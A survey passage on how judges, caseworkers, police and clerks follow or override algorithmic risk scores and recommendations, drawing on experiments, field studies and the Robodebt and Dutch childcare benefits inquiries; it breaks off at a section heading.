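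Citizens responded differently in an experiment on the recommendations that police systems give to the public. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that any form of explanation increased trust, including instructions on how to get the result the citizen wanted. (One of their two studies had 1,005 participants.) They suggest that people may appreciate the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. Explanations may have affected police officers less because an officer choosing where to stand already has her own view. However, if people trust a system more whatever its explanation contains, the explanation will not help them notice the system's errors.

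### When a score changes the weight of risk

A score may also change how much an official cares about risk, in addition to changing her estimate of it. A judge deciding bail has to balance the defendant's liberty and the harm that jail would do to him against the risk that he will disappear or commit a crime. If seeing a score makes her give more weight to risk, bail policy has changed without a decision by the legislature.

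Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated these two effects in an experiment with 2,140 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About half the participants made bail decisions. The others made decisions about government loans for home improvements, where the aim of supporting people on low incomes conflicts with the aim of avoiding loans that will not be repaid. In each setting, half the participants saw a predictive score for each person but no recommendation.

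Green and Chen had three-quarters of participants make 30 yes/no decisions each and the rest estimate the risk of 40 people. They separated the tasks because asking decision-makers for a risk estimate would have made them all think about risk. They then used the average estimate for a defendant as the risk that decision-makers perceived in him, with separate averages for participants who saw the score and those who did not.

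| | Bail, no score | Bail, with score | Loans, no score | Loans, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Quality of risk estimates (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Detained or refused a loan | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

In the loans setting, the score made estimates much lower and more accurate, yet participants refused about as many loans as before. To find out why, Green and Chen fitted this model, leaving aside terms for differences between participants and cases:

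log-odds of a refusal or detention = a + b × risk + c × score + d × risk × score

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a refusal or detention and the chance of the opposite decision. "Risk" is the perceived risk, and "score" is 1 if participants saw a score and 0 if they did not. If the score only improved people's estimates of risk, c and d would both be zero. A positive c means that people who saw the score were more cautious at every level of risk, if d is zero. A positive d means they reacted more strongly as risk increased.

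For loans, c was positive and d close to zero. Participants who perceived an applicant's risk as 30% had an 8.7% chance of refusing the loan without the score and an 18.8% chance with it. In a simulation where the score changed only the risk estimates, refusals fell from 22.2% to 14.9%. When Green and Chen added the change in caution, refusals rose to 23.2%, which cancelled the benefit of the better estimates.

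In bail decisions, participants who saw the score gave more weight to risk. The score reduced the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, but raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60%. In the simulations, this change in weighting reduced detention for both Black and white defendants, but more for white defendants, which widened the gap between the two groups from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Participants did not seem to notice these effects. Those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, even though they were doing so more.

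The loan result has another possible explanation. People who are not asked for a percentage may simply refuse the applicants who look worst, perhaps one in five. A score that lowers every applicant's estimated risk would leave the ranking mostly unchanged, so refusals would stay the same even if nobody had become more cautious. Green and Chen measured estimates and decisions in different people, so this is hard to rule out. It does not cast doubt on the wider racial gap in bail decisions, because that gap also grew in participants' actual decisions, from 8.8 to 10.4 points.

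The participants were not officials either. Green and Chen cite research showing that judges share many of the public's biases and that financial professionals are even more prone to some of them. They also describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. The risk score made prison more likely for a poor defendant and less likely for a better-off one, but the experiment could not show whether judges had changed their estimates of risk or the weight they gave to it.

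### Overseers of a discriminatory program

Agencies, and sometimes lawmakers, rely on human overseers to reject discriminatory recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this safeguard in an experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a generic program that discriminated, and others from a program designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow the recommendations of either program.

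In an earlier account of the project, EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the advice. The two findings are compatible, because people can give little weight to both programs and still treat them alike. EU Policy Lab (2025) added that the fair program reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove the influence of the overseers' own biases.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Overseers choose 100 times between a man and an equally qualified woman, and pick the man 60 times if they decide alone. They adopt a program's choice in a random 30% of cases, whether the program is fair or discriminatory. If the discriminatory program recommends the man 70 times, he gets the job 63 times. If the fair program recommends him 50 times, he gets it 57 times, because the overseers still follow their own preference in the other 70% of cases. Telling them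 to trust the software more would make hiring fairer with the fair program but less fair with the discriminatory one.

Even a well-meaning overseer might struggle to tell the two programs apart. A recommendation to hire a particular man can look reasonable on its own, and the discrimination appears only when somebody compares many decisions. An agency that wants to detect discrimination should therefore give someone the totals as well as the individual files.

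The remedy also depends on why overseers fail. After the experiment, the researchers held interviews and workshops with participants, policymakers and experts on fair AI. According to the European Commission, knowing why people use AI unfairly could show whether to restrict those who misuse it deliberately or to help those who mean well. Training might help an overseer who has not noticed a pattern, but not one who agrees with it. The experiment covered company and bank staff, so it is most relevant to public work in recruitment and lending, and less relevant to policing or child protection.

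### Managers and the decision to use AI

Managers, by contrast, decide whether their staff will have the software at all. Kim, whose argument about machine discretion appeared earlier, examines this kind of choice in his dissertation with data from a survey experiment. In one chapter, he considers whether information about an AI's performance and taking responsibility for its use affect the willingness of people in organisations to use it, and compares the public and private sectors. Kim starts from the premise that an efficient organisation gets rid of agents that perform badly, which raises the question of whether people would treat a poorly performing AI the same way.

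A public manager's willingness to use a program also depends on who must answer for its errors. If she must, she may refuse a program that makes fewer errors than her staff, even though claimants would benefit. If nobody must, she may accept it too easily. The comparison between sectors is useful because a company can often count the cost of errors in its accounts, whereas a benefits agency may never learn how many people it wrongly refused. Managers who say in a survey that they are willing to use a system may still not buy one, because that decision also involves budgets, unions and the minister.

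### Results for the public and for officials

These experiments do not support the idea that people defer to a machine simply because it is a machine. Their own beliefs seem to matter more. Dutch civil servants did not follow advice selectively along ethnic lines, while Dutch police officers preferred advice that matched their intuition. An official may well distrust an ethnic stereotype, particularly after a scandal, but regard her professional intuition as expertise. Researchers could test this by giving the same officials advice that sometimes matches a stereotype and sometimes matches their training.

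Experience does not necessarily make people better at using advice. Green and Chen mention evidence that experts use algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople, but also evidence that experts can override some of a program's errors in practice. We therefore cannot assume that experiments with the public exaggerate the problems officials would have.

Some experiments also include members of the public, as the people affected by decisions. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans to choose who should check welfare applications, varying the reviewers' characteristics at random. Participants expected AI to be more efficient than officials but less able to apply equity. In general they preferred a Black woman with five or six years of training. When no Black official was available, Black participants showed no clear preference between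 other officials and AI. The experiment shows what kind of reviewer people would accept, but not how an official would use a machine's recommendation.

### Advice in the form of a draft

These results are harder to apply to a language model that drafts the whole decision with reasons. Selten's officers formed a view of two locations and compared it with the system's advice. A caseworker who starts from a finished letter may never form her own view. The earlier tests, in which one model wrote sound arguments for opposite results, show how convincing such a letter can be. But she can ask a language model follow-up questions, while the officers had only a fixed explanation.

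In a randomised trial with caseworkers or tax staff, researchers could put a known error in some of the software's drafts. For the claimant who started work on 28 March, one draft might count from her first day of work and another from her first wages. If the manual clearly specified which date to use, researchers could measure how many caseworkers corrected the wrong draft and how long they took. They should also ask some caseworkers to write down their own answer before seeing the draft. If those caseworkers caught more errors, the agency would have a simple safeguard, though it would lose some of the time the software was supposed to save.

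### What a short case leaves out

Green and Chen's participants spent an average of 19 minutes on the whole session. Even if the session had consisted only of cases, those making decisions would have averaged only 38 seconds on each of their 30. Some real bail decisions also take only a few minutes, but a caseworker with a queue of files saves time whenever she accepts a recommendation without checking it. A participant who has all the facts on one page has nothing to look up, so the experiment cannot show whether she would have stopped looking. Failing to look for further information is half of the definition of automation bias, and probably the half that a heavy workload affects most.

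The participants also had little to lose. Green and Chen paid everyone three dollars, with a bonus of up to one dollar for accurate estimates but none for good decisions. A judge who releases a man despite a high score may see her name in the newspaper if he commits a crime, while hardly anyone will hear about a defendant she kept in jail who would not have offended. An agency may also require staff to justify every departure from the software's advice. An officer who trusts her own judgement in an anonymous survey might follow the system at work for either reason.

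People who use a system for months may learn which of its recommendations to ignore. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of real case discussions and found that workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. Researchers who used only such scores in an experiment might conclude that the software had no influence. People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience, because a judge, for example, gets no feedback on the defendants she jails.

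Participants in these experiments also decide about people they never meet. Meeting a claimant may give a caseworker a good reason to reject the program's advice, but she may also dislike the claimant's manner and find a warning from the program more convincing than she would have from the file alone.

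## Field studies of officials working with machines

Field studies follow officials whose decisions, unlike those made in an experiment, can send someone to jail or have other real consequences. These officials also have a queue of cases, a manager and sometimes an election to think about. Some researchers use court or hospital records to compare outcomes with and without machine advice. Others interview staff or watch them at work, which reveals less about outcomes but more about how staff work around a system.

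### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation to the score. If a defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested was low or moderate, the recommendation was not to set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail, but the judge could still set it.

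The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. It actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar who studied the policy in 2018, also found that its effects faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. She compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the policy recommended nothing new. To take invented figures, suppose judges spared 40% of the first group money bail before the policy and 62% afterwards, while the share for high-risk defendants rose from 10% to 12%. She assumes that the first group's share would also have risen by 2 percentage points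 without the policy, and attributes the other 20 points to the policy, a 50% increase on the original 40%. Albright's actual estimate was also an increase of about 50%.

The policy also obliged judges to consider the scores, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she estimated that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants close to the high-risk threshold. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges hardly needed a score to recognise as low risk.

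An increase of this size seems to conflict with a 4-point rise in releases. The discrepancy may be partly because Albright counted whether judges set money bail, not whether defendants left jail. Defendants who can pay bail will leave jail either way, so a large change in how often judges set it can produce a small change in releases.

Albright thinks the recommendation reduced judges' fear of blame, because if a judge follows it and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed it. Her results count against the idea that judges respond only to new information about risk, since the method of calculating the scores had not changed. But judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted, or followed it because that was quicker, and either would have produced the same increase.

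In slides for an earlier version of the paper, Albright reported that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. This resembles the selective adherence in the second Dutch experiment on teachers, although the judges may have known things about the defendants that the score left out.

### A release option removed at the immigration agency

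United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool in deciding whether to detain migrants or release them while their cases continue. The tool could originally recommend release, but the agency removed that option in 2017. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman, who found that release rates fell by 50% after the change. The agency altered the tool's predictions at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from removing the release recommendation.

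Whoever ordered the change influenced every later case without deciding any of them. A frontline officer could still favour release, but the software would no longer recommend it. Here the software helped senior officials direct frontline staff, whereas Bovens and Zouridis had expected software to increase the power of system designers. The designers only had to carry out the order. Kentucky used the same technique for the opposite purpose when it added a recommendation for leniency.

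### When judges override the score

The police experiment in the last section left open whether officers were right to trust their own judgement more than the system's. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) could answer this question for bail judges, using records of 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain, or 18% overall.

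A judge may override a recommendation simply because she is more lenient than the people who designed the tool. To set such differences aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

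Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again, and a positive difference means that the overrides did harm. In an invented example, the judge releases 80 people and the algorithm would also release 80, with 72 people on both lists. Three of the eight people released only by the judge commit misconduct, compared with one of the eight whom only the algorithm would have released. The judge's releases therefore lead to two more cases of misconduct per 80 people, a difference of 2.5 percentage points.

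The judge jailed the other eight defendants the algorithm would have released, which is the selective-labels problem again. Angelova and colleagues also used the near-random assignment of cases to deal with it. Suppose that judges who released 80% of low-scoring defendants had a misconduct rate of 14%, and judges who released 90% had a rate of 15%. Extending that line to a 100% release rate gives 16%. The result depends heavily on this step. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, with the extremes coming from assuming the best or the worst about everyone in jail. However, Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended the line in several different ways.

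On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

These more accurate judges had about as much experience as their colleagues and similar politics, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographics such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which police said someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

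A ban on overrides would therefore have reduced misconduct on average, but the court would have lost the contribution of its best judges. These judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video link and generally lasted less than five minutes. Their advantage came from noticing written details, such as an officer's note about mental illness, rather than from meeting defendants. This is evidence that some officials use details the score leaves out, but not that they need to meet the person to do so.

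In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a score made much less difference. Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 on about 1,900 cases in which chance determined whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor score described earlier. Receiving it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Tentative evidence suggested that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. Ben-Michael and colleagues' finding that the tool's recommendations were unnecessarily harsh came from the same trial's data, so the judge may have been right to give them little weight.

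### Child-protection scores

Child-protection staff who receive reports of abuse or neglect decide which families to investigate. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in which teams could see a predictive score for some children but not for others. In a sample of more than 4,000 children, hospital treatment for injuries was roughly 30% lower when teams could see the score. This outcome matters much more than whether staff agree with a program, but few children need such treatment, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

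The teams did not achieve this simply by following the score. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score may have let them concentrate on other details of the allegation. That would fit the case discussions Eiermann and colleagues studied, in which workers disregarded mid-range scores.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania also uses a score to screen calls. For a time, a software fault gave staff some wrong scores. In a 2020 study, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared these with the scores the tool should have displayed. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They had the caller's account and the family's records, which could show that a score did not fit the case.

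The overseers in Gaudeul's experiment did worse with a discriminatory program, probably because a wrong score can conflict with the facts in a single file, while discrimination is usually hard to detect from one file alone.

Staff in Allegheny County seem to have reduced racial inequality. In 2022, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children, compared with 9% in the staff's actual decisions. Staff said in interviews that they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for the algorithm's limitations. The smaller disparity does not prove that they investigated the right families. Discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky, according to Albright's slides, which reported that judges' departures from the recommendations favoured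 white defendants.

### Job centres in Poland and police in two cities

Staff in Polish job centres hardly ever overrode the computer program that sorted unemployed people into three categories. From 2014, clerks interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the program assigned a category that determined what help the person could get. People in the third category could get very little. Clerks were allowed to change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties organisation, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The reasons it gave included lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abolished the scheme in 2019.

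The figure counts only the cases in which clerks changed the category, so it does not prove that they agreed with the computer in all the others. A clerk who thinks someone needs a training course can repeat a question, or pick a different answer from the list, before the program calculates anything.

The way superiors organise the use of a system also affects how much discretion staff keep. In a 2021 article, Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels compared the police forces of Berlin and Amsterdam, which both used software to forecast where crimes were likely. In Berlin, the software became part of a strict hierarchy, a pattern they call an "algorithmic cage". In Amsterdam, it became an "algorithmic colleague", whose forecasts officers weighed alongside their professional judgement. The comparison is good evidence that the technology alone does not determine the result. With only one force of each kind,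 though, it is hard to separate the effect of hierarchy from other differences between the two cities.

### Staff who control what they enter

Labour inspectors in Italy are supposed to tell workers who want to report an employer that they can do so online. Paraciani and Rizza, in *Digital and analogical discretion*, analysed interviews with 15 inspectors and with 12 caseworkers in care services for elderly people. One inspector ignored the instruction and accepted complaints at the counter. Another took a man who knew too little Italian into the office and filled in the form with him. A caseworker treated telephone calls from elderly carers as formal requests, although the rules did not allow this, and sometimes entered them online later.

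These officials used their discretion before the software had any data to process. A caseworker could do the same with the late report by entering the date of the first wages as the date of the event, and no override would appear in the records.

Most of the staff in these stories are being helpful, as one might expect when officials describe their own work. Paraciani and Rizza point out that officials can also break rules to deny people access, but those who do are less likely to tell a researcher.

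Paraciani and Rizza also summarise older studies of how frontline discretion survives. In 2011, Buffat found that an electronic document system gave managers much more information, but they had too little time to understand the work behind it, so caseworkers kept as much discretion as before. In 2012, Weller described a French caseworker who used satellite measurements to save a farmer from a penalty. The caseworker knew the land in enough detail to challenge the automated decision.

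A workaround can help one client without changing the system for anyone else. Rossi, Tuurnas and Stenvall (2024), in *Street-level bureaucrats as policymakers in the implementation of information system*, analysed interviews with ten social-services staff in the Finnish city of Vantaa. Their new system, Apotti, came from Epic Systems. Danish and Norwegian authorities had bought Epic's software for healthcare, but the Finnish version also had to serve social care. Individual workers had considerable freedom in how they implemented the system, but conditions in the wider organisation limited their influence over it.

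De Boer and Raaphorst's *Automation and discretion* (2021), which used data on 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors, found that inspectors thought they had less discretion when they worked with automated systems. Automation also made them apply rules more strictly and, contrary to the researchers' expectations, pay more attention to other people's opinions, such as those of fellow inspectors. The loss of perceived discretion explained neither change. An inspector who says that automation has made her less free may be describing her experience accurately, but we would still have to look at her decisions to find out what had changed.

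### Older findings and UK local authorities

Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017 covers much of the earlier research. They use "digital discretion" to mean computer systems that influence or replace officials' judgement. They suggest that such systems can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. For instance, a benefits office might treat claimants more equally, but its staff might get to know them less well.

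Busch and Henriksen conclude that street-level bureaucracy is shrinking as more officials operate computers instead of meeting clients. They add that the effect depends partly on policy-makers and on how professionalised the frontline staff are. This helps to explain why judges and Polish clerks respond so differently to advice. Their main conclusion is harder to apply to the Italian inspectors, who kept meeting people even though they had an online form.

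*Smart Technology and the Emergence of Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Vogl, Seidelin and colleagues, 2020) studied UK local authorities through a survey, interviews and two case studies. Councils were at an early stage of adopting predictive tools and programs that could act with some independence. Vogl and colleagues argue that discretion did not simply pass from frontline staff to system designers, because people from several groups helped design and introduce the tools. They advise councils to rely on their own staff as far as possible, since outsiders may not know local needs. The Finnish case shows what can go wrong when an organisation relies on outsiders, although we cannot tell from ten interviews how much of the difficulty came from buying software designed elsewhere.

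### Language models in frontline work

Research on language models in government has so far focused more on time and record-keeping than on decisions. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarises text. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that users estimated saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Such estimates can be inaccurate, and the figure does not show whether any decision about a citizen changed.

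In 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied social workers who used AI to transcribe and summarise their conversations with clients. One social worker said the software had recorded suicidal thoughts that the client had never expressed. If nobody corrects such an error, a colleague who opens the file months later may mistake it for the social worker's own observation and act on it.

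The Italian inspectors could influence a system because they decided what went into it. A social worker who lets a language model write the notes gives up some of that influence, even if she makes every later decision herself. She can keep it only by checking the notes carefully.

### Why overrides are frequent in some offices and rare in others

*Judging Risk* recounts a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. Polish clerks changed about one category in 170. Both groups were formally allowed to disagree, so permission alone cannot explain the difference.

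Professional standing probably explains part of why some officials override algorithms more often than others. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, point out that most American jurisdictions with pretrial risk assessment tools generally cannot require judges to follow them. A clerk in a job centre has a manager who can question every change. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial services officers could recommend an override only with a supervisor's approval, and did so in about 8% of cases. Judges in the same court needed nobody's approval and overrode the algorithm in 18%. The two jobs differ in other ways, so the need for approval may not account for the whole gap.

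Lack of time can make officials either more or less likely to follow a machine's recommendation. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes bail hearings as a setting where judges lack both information and time. This ought to make a ready-made recommendation attractive, but judges in Angelova's study often overrode it within minutes, because disagreeing took them no longer than agreeing. Disagreeing takes longer for a clerk who has to defend a change, and a target for completed interviews would make the extra minutes harder to spare. Measuring how much longer it takes to disagree than to agree would therefore be more useful than measuring only the time available for each case.

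Fear of blame also affects judges. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* argues that political methods of choosing and retaining judges press them to ignore recommendations for release, since a judge may lose her post if someone she releases commits a crime. This fits Kentucky, where a recommendation offered judges some protection but many still set money bail. It also fits the pretrial services officers, since nearly all the overrides they recommended were harsher than the algorithm's advice. But it does not fit the judges in the same city, who rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. The law there directed them to release most defendants, and they seem to have taken it seriously.

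Officials also override a score when they have information that the score leaves out. Staff in Allegheny County had the caller's account, which may have helped them reject wrong scores. Most of the judges in Angelova's study also had additional facts but used them badly. The override rate alone therefore does not show whether human control is working or whether the software is good. To find out, an agency has to check what happened in the cases where its staff disagreed with the software, though it can only estimate some outcomes, such as how people held in jail would have behaved if released.

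The frequent overrides in American courts agree with the experiments in which people did not defer to a machine simply because it was a machine. The Polish figure seems to contradict those experiments, but the participants in the experiments had no manager to answer to, and no caller's account or knowledge of the land to help them catch an error. Experiments may therefore underestimate both how often staff give in to a system they distrust and how often experienced staff notice that a system is wrong.

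## Inquiries into automated decisions that went wrong

Researchers who study a working system need the agency to give them access. Inquiries can compel officials to hand over emails and testify under oath, though usually years after the harm. Inquiries, courts and auditors have examined three failures in unusual detail: Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts; the Dutch childcare benefits scandal; and MiDAS, the software that Michigan used to find fraud in unemployment claims. In each case an agency wrongly demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people, many of them poor.

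### Robodebt's income averaging

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases their benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in Robodebt, explains how the scheme departed from this rule. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked her to prove that she had reported correctly, and demanded repayment if she did not.

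A hypothetical worker earns 2,600 dollars a fortnight for 10 fortnights of the year and nothing for the other 16, when she claims benefit and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her annual pay of 26,000 dollars assigns her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. In this example, the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above 100.

| Invented figures, dollars per fortnight | 10 fortnights in work | 16 fortnights on benefit |
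|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | 2,600 | 0 |
| Averaged pay | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit received | 0 | 600 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | 0 | 600 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | Not claimed | 150 |
| Apparent debt | 0 | 450 |

Over 16 fortnights the apparent debt is 7,200 dollars, although she owes nothing. A second worker who earned 1,000 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights, and hid it while claiming benefits for 16 of them, would have the same annual pay but a real debt of 7,200 dollars. Nobody can distinguish the two cases using only the annual figure. Averaging works for people with steady pay, but people who move on and off benefits often have irregular work.

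In *Fearful and forceless*, an opinion piece on the aftermath, Jones writes that the scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. Some of these people had probably been overpaid benefits, but the department had not established that lawfully. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might need payslips from jobs they had left years before.

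Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024), recounts in its overview of the affair that the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The government also repaid what it had collected, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation.

### What each level knew about Robodebt

The government wanted savings from the welfare budget. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 a briefing for Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services, still mentioned legal constraints. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March left out both the averaging and the legal problem.

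The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had deliberately told two Social Services officials that the revised scheme would not use averaging, and had deleted the reference to averaging from the proposal. The Commission called this serious corrupt conduct, but was not satisfied that he had intended to mislead the Cabinet committee. The two officials later realised that the scheme did involve averaging, but by then they had accepted their colleagues' view that it was lawful.

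The royal commission that investigated Robodebt in 2022 and 2023 concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal objection had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not think he should have noticed. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, and ministers relied on the departments' assurances and on summaries from the Department of Finance. It also thought that officials would probably have reassured him if he had asked. But even if one question might not have stopped the scheme, he could still have had a duty to ask it.

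Managers measured savings and the number of reviews completed. A former compliance officer testified to the royal commission about a "total obsession" with performance indicators, and said that managers effectively told staff who raised concerns to shut up. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a rushed timetable, pressure from a senior manager and profound ignorance of social security law in the compliance branch contributed to Withnell's conduct.

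The officials who designed the scheme believed they were automating an old practice. Compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort, after looking for payslips and contacting employers without success. The designers kept the averaging but removed the officer's search, which they thought made no difference in principle. If a recipient didn't answer, the software went straight to averaging. An officer who phoned the invented worker's employer might have learned of her ten fortnights of work, but the new process left her to prove them herself.

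Frontline staff noticed the problem early. In a submission reprinted by Riotact (2023), a former employee recalled that colleagues at a service centre had considered averaging illegal and unfair "from day one". The Canberra Times reports that other public servants told the royal commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously. Staff also had little power over what the system did next. In an advocate's account reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022), the agency confirmed that the record of a client with a brain injury carried a note to pause debt recovery during a review, but the debt collection team kept calling her.

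Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. The tribunal did not routinely publish these first-level decisions, so one recipient's successful appeal did little to help others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing such decisions when they involve significant points of law, and setting up a system to bring them to the attention of senior officials.

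The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could have stopped the scheme in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled or attempted to mislead his office. She left the 2014 legal advice out of one reply, and a later reply claimed that the advice had concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law. The scheme continued for more than two years, until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court that November.

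The anti-corruption findings will not lead to prosecutions of Withnell or Wilson. Both made important admissions during the investigation, but prosecutors cannot legally use them in criminal proceedings, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission judged the remaining evidence too weak. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. A separate inquiry found that two former heads of Human Services and ten other public servants had breached the public service code of conduct, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS.

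### The Dutch rule that took back the whole benefit

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax authority's benefits department took the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit for that year.

In a hypothetical example, childcare costs 10,000 euros, the benefit covers 9,000 and the mother should pay the remaining 1,000 but pays only 600. Under the all-or-nothing interpretation, she has to return all 9,000 euros. If the department instead covered its usual 90% of the 9,600 euros actually paid, she would be entitled to 8,640 euros and return 360.

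The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the strict interpretation until October 2019, when it decided that the legislation left room for a proportionate result. In a 2021 review of its own rulings, the court's administrative division acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. Officials and judges had therefore treated that interpretation as the legislature's command, although they had some discretion to read the legislation differently.

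Ministers and members of parliament had encouraged strict enforcement. In 2013, reports that Bulgarians had fraudulently collected Dutch benefits caused a political outcry, and the government promised a harder line. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary report of December 2020, describes how the department's extra anti-fraud work had to recover its own costs. Managers therefore had more reason to count the money they recovered than the families they had wrongly accused.

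One anti-fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped benefits for their customers as a group, assuming that about 80% were cheating. Parents who asked what was wrong with their paperwork often got no clear answer. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families who had used one such agency. The same year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the department, told her superiors in a memo that it had acted wrongly in this case and should compensate the parents. They did not follow her advice. In December 2024 she became the state secretary responsible for compensating the victims.

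According to the Dutch cabinet's later summary, the 2020 report concluded that the benefits administration had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognised as a victim. It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents and was still processing claims in 2025.

A second, broader parliamentary inquiry covered anti-fraud policy and public services in general. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), went to parliament in February 2024, according to *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening* (2024) from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2024) records that in October a member of parliament reminded ministers of the report's conclusion that another benefits scandal could happen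 tomorrow. The outgoing government had left the full response to its successor, which sent it in December 2024.

### The Dutch risk model

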